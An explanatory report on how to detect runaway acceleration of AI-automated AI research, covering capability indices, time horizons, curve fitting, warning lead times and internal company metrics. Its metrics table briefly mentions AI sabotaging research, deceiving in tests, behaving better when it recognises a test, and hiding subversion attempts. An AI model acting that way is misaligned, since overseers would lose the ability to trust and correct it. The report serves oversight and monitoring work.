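# Indicators that automated AI research is accelerating out of control

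## What runaway AI research would mean and what a warning must achieve

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building new AI systems and improving existing ones. AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do any part of AI R&D, from writing code to choosing experiments. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

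The concern is a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research and faster research produces better AI. A runaway is progress that keeps speeding up because of this loop and outpaces people's ability to understand and stop it. An indicator is a quantity that people track to help judge whether a runaway has begun or is near. Possible indicators include test scores and how researchers at AI companies divide their time.

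The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes this proviso, but several recent retellings leave it out.

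Good's conclusion does not follow automatically. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loop can die out if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short. Good's argument also starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, whereas today's loop started with machines that do part of the work. The change may be gradual, with no single invention to watch for, which is why people look for indicators.

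### The steps of AI research and what AI does in them

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work into four stages.

Researchers begin with ideas, such as a new training method or a guess about why a model misbehaves. AI can propose and rank them. In an early experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

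AI has helped most with designing experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and gathering data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, describes an employee of a leading company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built without them.

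Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program. A large training run is harder, because people have to spread it over many machines and watch for failures. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found that an obscure debugging option was responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would have expected this to take two to three days.

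Analysis comes last and informs the next round of ideas. AI systems draw the charts and look for patterns across runs. They also grade the output of other models on a scale no human staff could match.

AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and that ordering seems to have held. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Agents did less well in an experiment described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), where they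 received research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded their work. They could build what an experiment required, but they did not adjust when an approach had plainly failed. The two results are compatible, because agents do well when they can use a score to track their progress and much worse when they have to decide what would count as an answer.

Stages that don't speed up limit how much faster a whole project can go. If people spend a tenth of a project's time choosing what to try, and don't get faster at it, the project can go at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes.

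### Fast, accelerating and self-sustaining progress

Discussions of runaway AI research often treat three different situations as one. The table gives invented figures for three companies, with progress measured in points on a capability test.

| Company | Points gained in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Growth factor of chips and staff in each year | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Fast progress |
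| B | 10, 15, 22, 33 | 2, 3, 4, 6 | Accelerating progress |
| C | 10, 15, 22, 33 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Self-sustaining acceleration, if AI is the cause |

All three gain 80 points in four years. Company A is fast but steady, and was ahead of the others until the end. Acceleration means a rise in the rate of progress, which B and C both have. B bought its acceleration by adding chips and staff at an ever faster rate, and would lose it if the money ran out. C sped up without any faster growth in outside inputs. If that happened because AI was improving AI, and not because of a lucky run of ideas, then C's acceleration is self-sustaining. Nobody could tell B from C by looking at test scores. (Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the acceleration must continue with no growth in outside inputs at all.)

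Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" for all of these, so the narrower terms are safer. According to a 2026 note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some people, including Elon Musk, apply the phrase to any feedback from AI to AI, which would cover company A. Others require growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's article uses the phrase only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. This differs from the growth definition because a fully automated laboratory could still make slow progress. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's article, has since distinguished a "maximalist" sense from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

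### Effective compute, labour uplift and experiment compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Two companies with identical chips can end up with very different models, because one has better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers put both on one scale. Suppose a new method reaches a given level of capability with a third of the compute that the old one needed. Its efficiency gain is 3, and 10 units of compute now do what 30 used to do. In general:

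effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Training compute can be counted, at least in principle, but efficiency is much harder to measure. The article's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The gain can also depend on scale. In one comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design, the gain was 6.3-fold at a small scale and 26-fold with thirty times as much compute. So some of what looks like research progress may appear only because a company bought more chips.

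Efficiency gains come from research, which requires both people's work and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Experiments use most of the R&D compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the research work people get done in a given time, does not directly increase the supply of chips, so a researcher with ten times as many ideas still has the same machines to test them on.

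This is why a labour uplift of 4 does not mean progress four times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning, and round numbers make it easy to follow:

- Say training compute grows 3-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, so that effective compute grows 30-fold.
- To move twice as fast, the company must fit two years of growth into one, which is 30 × 30 = 900-fold.
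- If training compute still grows only 3-fold, efficiency has to grow 300-fold. That is about two and a half years of ordinary efficiency gains in one year, since 10 to the power 2.5 is roughly 300.
- If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour. Making research 2.5 times as productive then takes a labour uplift of about 2.5², or 6.

In this example, the labour uplift is 6 and the progress multiplier is 2. The progress multiplier is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Cotra's range for the uplift is about 4 to 9, and the uplift has to keep rising as the easy ideas run out. Weighting labour and experiments equally is a simplifying assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how far the two can replace each other, which was inconclusive.

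### What a useful warning requires

Suppose that on some particular day AI's help with research becomes strong enough to feed on itself. Statisticians call such a day a change point. After it, a warning is useful only if four things happen before the runaway passes the point of no return, beyond which halting would no longer work. An indicator has to move far enough to raise an alarm, and the time this takes is the detection delay. Then someone has to confirm that the alarm is real, people with authority have to decide what to do, and the halt has to take effect. The condition is:

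detection delay + time to confirm + time to decide + time to halt < time from the change point to the point of no return

Lead time is the time between the alarm and the point of no return. Suppose the alarm comes 5 months after the change point and the point of no return comes at 12 months, so the lead time is 7 months. If confirming the alarm takes 3 months, deciding takes 2 and halting takes 1, the halt succeeds with a month to spare. If the people watching the indicator first wait for two more monthly readings to be sure, the halt comes a month too late.

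Nobody knows the right-hand side of that condition. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which an enormous acceleration happens secretly inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them. Faster progress also shortens the time available. The steps on the left depend on people and institutions, and Chan and colleagues note that their responses may not speed up along with AI. Automation could slow those steps further by producing more experiments and code than anyone can review. It could also help, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with human staff.

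Confirmation alone can take months, even when a company cooperates. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. (A threshold is the value of an indicator at which someone has said they will act.) METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the pace of the company's progress had roughly doubled. Nothing terrible happened in those sixteen weeks, but the same delay would have used up half the lead time in the invented example above.

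### Leading and lagging indicators, misses and false alarms

Leading indicators, which move before the change they warn of, can shorten the detection delay. Chan and colleagues treat tests of AI on research tasks as leading indicators, because AI has to be able to do the work before it can speed it up. The scores of publicly released models are a lagging indicator, meaning they move after the change, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

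Earlier indicators are usually less reliable. A model can pass coding tests and still fail to make programmers faster. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed developers down in some cases. A lagging indicator, such as the measured rate of progress, tracks what people care about much more closely, but by the time it changes, part of the lead time is gone.

A warning system can miss a runaway, either by raising no alarm or by raising one too late to act on. It can also raise a false alarm, when the change it is meant to detect has not happened. Lowering the threshold for any one indicator brings earlier alarms but more false ones, and raising it does the reverse. Better data can reduce both kinds of error at once.

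The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster without any one company speeding up, which could cause a false alarm. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Todd leaves open whether a real acceleration will follow.

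More data may not settle such arguments. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop with participants who held different assumptions about how AI research works and who could therefore interpret the same new evidence differently. Their report concludes that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

### Five views and the questions that divide them

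There are five main views on what to watch:

1. Watch the trend in capability scores, because a runaway should eventually bend it upwards and outsiders can check it.
2. Measure automation inside the AI companies, because the way they do research should change before their models' scores do.
3. Measure the strength of the feedback, meaning how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, because that determines whether an acceleration can sustain itself.
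4. Set limits in advance instead of waiting for an alarm, because the alarm may come too late.
5. Treat fast progress as possibly just fast progress, because shortages of chips, data or human judgement may stop the loop from running away.

These views differ on four questions. How soon can anyone detect a change of pace in noisy data? Can anyone attribute a speed-up to AI rather than to more chips, more staff or luck? What reading should trigger action, given the harm a false alarm would do? Is there enough time left to stop after a warning?

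## First view: watch the trend in capability scores

The case for watching capability scores is that runaway acceleration must eventually make them rise faster, whichever part of the research sped up first, and that outsiders can check the trend. They can test any released model themselves, and many scores are already public.

It is hard to turn benchmark scores into a trend. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and it can't distinguish between models that are all too weak for it, which score 0%, or all too strong for it, which score close to 100%. Epoch AI points out that models now improve so quickly that they spend very little time between these extremes. Measuring a trend over several years therefore requires combining many benchmarks.

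### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, estimated from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty, and a slope that measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects them:

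score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, a gap of 1.05. The table applies the equation to those two models and to a hypothetical successor that scores 1.05 higher than GPT-5. Both benchmarks in the table are invented and have a slope of 3.

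| Model | Capability | Score on an easier benchmark (difficulty 2.0) | Score on a harder benchmark (difficulty 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 23% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 88% | 7% |
| Imaginary successor | 3.70 | 99% | 65% |

For GPT-5 on the easier benchmark, the sum is 3 × (2.65 − 2.0) = 1.95, and σ(1.95) is 0.88. The two steps are equal on the index, but someone who saw only the easier benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped after GPT-5, while someone who saw only the harder one would think it had just begun.

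The scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 points on the index.

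A single capability score hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models scored higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues accept that capability has several dimensions but say that one number still predicts most scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² was 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit).

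Companies can also train models towards particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI concedes that this can raise scores without making a model generally better. Combining about 40 benchmarks dilutes the effect of training towards one of them, but it helps much less if companies train towards a whole type of problem, such as mathematics. Ho and colleagues suggest that users pick the benchmarks they trust most or give them more weight, though the method still needs enough models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

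### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time, which is easier to picture. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits an S-curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, so a model with a five-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person five hours. This doesn't mean that the model can do any five-hour job or that it works for five hours itself.

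GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was about 5 minutes, and GPT-5's in August 2025 was a little over 2 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

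When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the one for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, so the change of tasks alone made recent progress look about a quarter faster.

Saturation is a problem here too. Cotra's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were still hard enough to challenge it. People had completed and timed only 5 of METR's 31 longest tasks, so the human times for the rest were estimates. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks, and progress has stayed exponential on those that a computer can check.

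The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves, which is useful because detecting a change of pace depends more on the trend than on the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and estimates a horizon of 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. Its doubling time is 4.8 months, close to METR's.

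*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this easy range between 2023 and late 2024, so their horizons may have grown faster in those years than their abilities did. But their horizons kept doubling at least as fast afterward, so the easy range cannot explain the whole speed-up.

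### Straight lines, exponentials and the choice of scale

The two measures give very different pictures. The index has risen in nearly straight lines, while the time horizon has shot upwards. Yet they largely agree about the models. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in step with the capability score (R² of 0.85), and fitted this conversion:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

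Every extra 0.19 units of capability doubles the horizon, so steady progress on the index is exponential progress in hours.

Neither scale is obviously right. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but it was only slightly more than one doubling. The index has even steps because of the S-curve that Ho and colleagues chose, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. A critic can fairly object that whether progress looks constant or accelerating depends as much on the scale as on the models.

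Epoch AI replies that it is confident the index tracks one underlying factor, but admits that the factor is difficult to interpret. That may be enough for a warning system. If scores have followed a straight line for years and the line then bends, either the models or the tests have changed, and people can investigate which.

### The break in April 2024

Capability growth has already sped up once. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of frontier models, those that were the best in the world at release, and estimated the meeting point from the data. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that point, in April 2024, and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

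Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the public scale with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. The 90% interval for that ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Both intervals are wide because only 17 of the 149 models set a record. The evidence for a break is decent but not overwhelming. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, two lines beat a single line about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity.

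The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The mismatch probably arises because the two fitted lines have to meet. If scores jump when a new kind of model arrives, the steeper line has to start before the jump to reach them.

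If this explanation is right, the break was a real acceleration and not the start of a runaway. People had found a better way to train models. A score-based alarm would have gone off anyway, or nearly: Ho and colleagues had set their own threshold at a doubling of pace, which the break just missed. (When they tried the method on simulated data, it caught a doubling within two or three months but often raised false alarms.)

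METR's data show a similar speed-up in 2024, but they may not be fully independent confirmation. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time, and they focused more on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. METR's task set also combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. Either factor could make the trend look steeper without any change in the pace of research.

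The frontier also combines models from several companies, so it can appear to keep accelerating even if each company sped up only once. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 break reflected a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year but had their own, also roughly twofold, in late 2025. On this reading, the second break may have come from the same training method reaching Anthropic later.

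### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

A smooth curve might describe the speed-up as well as two straight lines do, but it would mean that the pace is still rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves. In the table, *y* is the score, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Equation | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
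| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A possible jump, then a new constant pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Pace keeps rising, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount every year |
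| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising, as quickly as p dictates |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Epoch AI fitted these to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2.

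A flexible curve can fit past data closely whether or not it predicts well, so Epoch AI tested each curve's predictions. It fitted the curve to the early part of the record, compared its predictions with later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. The main measure was the average error over the six months after each fit. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only mainline releases from the largest companies, and checked whether dropping a few observations would change which curve predicted best. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

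The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, since a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML makes little use of the skills that recent training has focused on, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break in the trend.

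Several of the other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split, and Epoch AI could not tell which one the growth follows. This is the main weakness of its result as a warning, because the reasoning split describes one step up and the hyperbolic curve describes an explosion. The data cannot yet separate such curves because they differ little at first. Suppose that scores are rising by 15 points a year, and that this pace stays constant on one curve but grows by 50% a year on another. After six months the first has gained 7.5 points and the second 8.3, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. After two years the gains are 30 and 46 points. By the time the curves have clearly separated, much of the lead time could be gone.

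### Code, mathematics and everything else

The three measures that accelerated focus on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that companies have deliberately targeted these fields, which are ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update included some tasks that are harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth doing is part of AI research, so an index dominated by coding tasks could rise quickly while that step still limits the rest of the research.

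Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. The widening matters more for detecting acceleration than the size of the gap, because a constant ratio would not change the doubling time. If it continues, benchmark scores could show an acceleration that the companies' own work does not.

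The apparent trend can also depend on the choice of success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that the 50% horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used too much computing power for companies to keep scaling it up quickly. Commenters on the article noticed that Opus 4.6's large jump at 50% disappeared at 80%, where the model fell on a straight line with its predecessors.

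### Claude Mythos Preview and models outside the public data

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release to the public. Earlier Claude models had followed a straight line on AECI, the company's internal version of the index, but Mythos Preview scored well above that line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on the jump, estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 points and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain of 8 points in two months.

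The size of the acceleration depends on where the new trend line starts. Anthropic calculated that the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the break is at Opus 4.5. If the break is at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. This small change in method more than doubles the estimated acceleration because a single model accounts for most of the difference from the old trend.

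Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI assistance, but withheld the details as "research-sensitive". The article suggests that extra training compute may have contributed. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This shows that one point is not enough to establish a new trend, but it doesn't prove that the jump was a fluke, because Opus 4.7 was probably too far along in development to benefit from Mythos Preview's help.

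Mythos Preview also shows how public data can miss unreleased models. Anthropic chose to publish its scores even though outsiders could not use the model, but another company might publish nothing. Even released models can be missing from the data for a while. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity delays some measurements and that METR skips some models altogether. Epoch AI can correct for saturated tests and revise its statistics, but it cannot plot a model that nobody outside the company has tested. Public scores would therefore not show a runaway until the company released a model or disclosed its results.

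The most recent score is ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the public index, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the trend for reasoning models, but call it "just one data point". *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method that gives better-justified ranges for the scores and changed recent models' scores by only about a point.

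A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro held the record with a score of 154. The best score has risen by 20 points since then, compared with 15.5 points a year on the trend since 2024, and the slowdown that some expected has not appeared. But Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4. If the true score was at the top of that range, the gain was about 16 points, which is close to the trend.

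## Second view: measure automation inside the AI companies

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, but the company's own researchers can start using it immediately. The second view therefore comes from measuring automation inside the companies. If AI is speeding up their research, staff should be handing more tasks to AI and checking more of its output, and the budget should be shifting from salaries to computing power. These changes should appear before the resulting models reach any public index.

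Chan and colleagues argue for measuring automation inside the AI companies, as do Toner and colleagues, who held a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Company records show what AI has already automated, whereas benchmarks show only what it could automate. Records can also show whether people still oversee the research. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The gap can grow even if reviewers work as hard as ever, because agents produce more work to review.

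### The 14 proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. They class the first two as leading indicators and warn that many of the rest lag, but they don't label each one. For the other labels in the table, tests and permissions count as leading indicators because they come before AI does the work, and records count as lagging indicators because they come after it.

| | Metric | What it measures | Leads or lags | How it can mislead |
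|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests on AI research tasks | How well AI alone does tasks such as replicating a paper | Leads | Test tasks are tidier than real research and may leak into training data |
| 2 | Comparisons with people | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Leads | Results depend on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
| 3 | Sabotage drills | How often safeguards catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | Leads | Drills don't show whether AI would try this unprompted |
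| 4 | Misalignment tests | How readily AI deceives, cheats or sabotages in a test | Leads | A model may recognise the test and behave better |
| 5 | Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given performance needs each year | Lags | Better data or larger training runs can also improve it |
| 6 | Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up their work | Lags | People misjudge their own speed |
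| 7 | High-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes major choices | Lags | Staff may play down AI's part |
| 8 | Researcher time | How researchers divide their hours | Lags | New company priorities also shift people's time |
| 9 | Escaped defects | How much AI-generated work has faults, at each level of review | Lags | Faults that nobody has found don't count |
| 10 | Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to undermine real research | Lags | Well-hidden attempts don't count |
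| 11 | Headcount and performance | How many researchers there are and how much their performance varies | Lags | Hiring also depends on funding, and AI can make staff more valuable |
| 12 | Compute by use | How a company divides its computing power | Lags | Customer demand also changes the shares |
| 13 | Capital share | How much of research spending goes on compute | Lags | Dearer chips and larger training runs also raise it |
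| 14 | AI permissions | What AI may do, and with what human approval | Leads | Approval may be a formality |

A metric that lags automation can still change before capability scores do. For example, researchers' working hours change only after AI has taken over some of their tasks, but that change may come months before the model they are building appears on the ECI.

A harder problem is that automation and the pace of progress need not rise together. Chan and colleagues describe a company where AI does almost all the work, but progress is limited by one task that humans still do, such as setting the direction of research. The metrics would show a great deal of automation even though progress had not accelerated. If AI then took over that last task, progress could jump while the metrics barely moved. This makes metrics that track the last human tasks (choosing, deciding and checking) more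 valuable than those that add up everything AI does.

### Time, compute and spending

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how researchers spend their time by using AI software to classify what is on their screens. The software would separate ordinary research, such as writing code or reading papers, from work with AI, such as instructing agents and checking their output. The company would then report the average share of time spent on each activity.

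These shares give an estimate of the speed-up if each project still needs as many hours of choosing what to try as it did before. For example, if those hours used to be 10% of the human time on a project and are now 50%, the whole project takes a fifth as much human time as it used to. The assumption of constant hours could easily be wrong. If researchers consider many more ideas because experiments are easier to run, choosing will take up more of their week without making any project shorter. The software would also miss thinking that people do away from a screen.

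Hours spent on review should be reported alongside the amount of work reviewed. If a team goes from reviewing 1,000 lines of code in 5 hours a week to reviewing 8,000 lines in 10 hours, its recorded oversight doubles, but the time spent on each line falls from 18 seconds to 4.5.

Internal inference means running finished models for a company's own staff, including their coding and research agents. Chan and colleagues propose comparing the compute it uses with the compute that serves customers, to help separate automation from ordinary growth. If both triple in a year, the company may simply be bigger, but if internal use grows thirtyfold while customer use triples, researchers have probably handed over much more of their work to AI. Toner and colleagues also suggest separating experiments designed mostly by people from those designed mostly by AI, which could show how far a company's leaders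 trust AI's judgement about research.

Companies already track their compute closely, because they plan and reserve hardware for large training runs months ahead. But competitors could learn a lot from the figures, and many companies stopped disclosing even their training compute in 2024.

Capital share is simpler:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

A company that spends $6 billion of an $8 billion research budget on compute has a capital share of 75%. If compute spending triples to $18 billion and other spending stays at $2 billion, the share rises to 90%. The rise would be the same whether the extra money paid for research agents, larger training runs or more expensive chips, so the share is weak evidence of automation without a breakdown of compute spending. It also becomes less sensitive as it rises, so tripling compute spending again would raise it only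 from 90% to 96%.

### Decisions and escaped defects

Staff would answer a short survey whenever they sign off on a high-stakes decision. Chan and colleagues' examples include whether to scale up a training run, how to divide compute among teams and whether to deploy a model. Staff would report whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged, and how they oversaw it. The answers would be subjective, and people may be reluctant to admit how much they relied on AI. Still, this metric comes closest to showing whether people are directing the research, and a company would need only a few dozen answers a year to see a change.

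To measure escaped defects, a company would randomly sample AI-generated code, data analyses and logs of how AI monitored training runs. For each item, it would record the kind of review it received, what was wrong, how serious it was and when someone found it. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, AI's work needs more checking than it used to.

This metric lags because reviewers may take months to find a fault. Recent work will also look cleaner than old work because reviewers have had less time to examine it. A fair comparison would count only faults found within, say, 90 days of the work. Even then, review methods that suit human mistakes may miss the mistakes AI makes. Comprehension audits, which test whether staff still understand their own systems, could reveal some of what a defect count misses.

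### Anthropic's figures

Even the share of code that AI writes depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% covers only code that staff merged into its main codebase. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Neither figure can rise much further, so neither could show a future acceleration.

Code per engineer, which has no such ceiling, was flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged 8 times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. A rough calculation also suggests an overstatement. If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, and engineers are unlikely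 to type more code by hand now than they did then. Anthropic says the remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's code that Anthropic's tracking missed.

Code output has also surged outside the AI companies. Anthropic notes that GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion code submissions in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Most programmers who use GitHub do not work on AI research, so a rise in code output is weak evidence that AI research in particular has sped up.

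Claude's success rate is more informative than how much it writes. On the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it, Claude succeeded about 26% of the time in November 2025 and 76% of the time in May 2026. A Claude model graded the sessions and counted one as a success only if the user did not need to correct the agent. The mix of tasks changes over time, which can move the rate in either direction. For example, if staff give Claude harder problems as they come to trust it more, the rate will understate the improvement.

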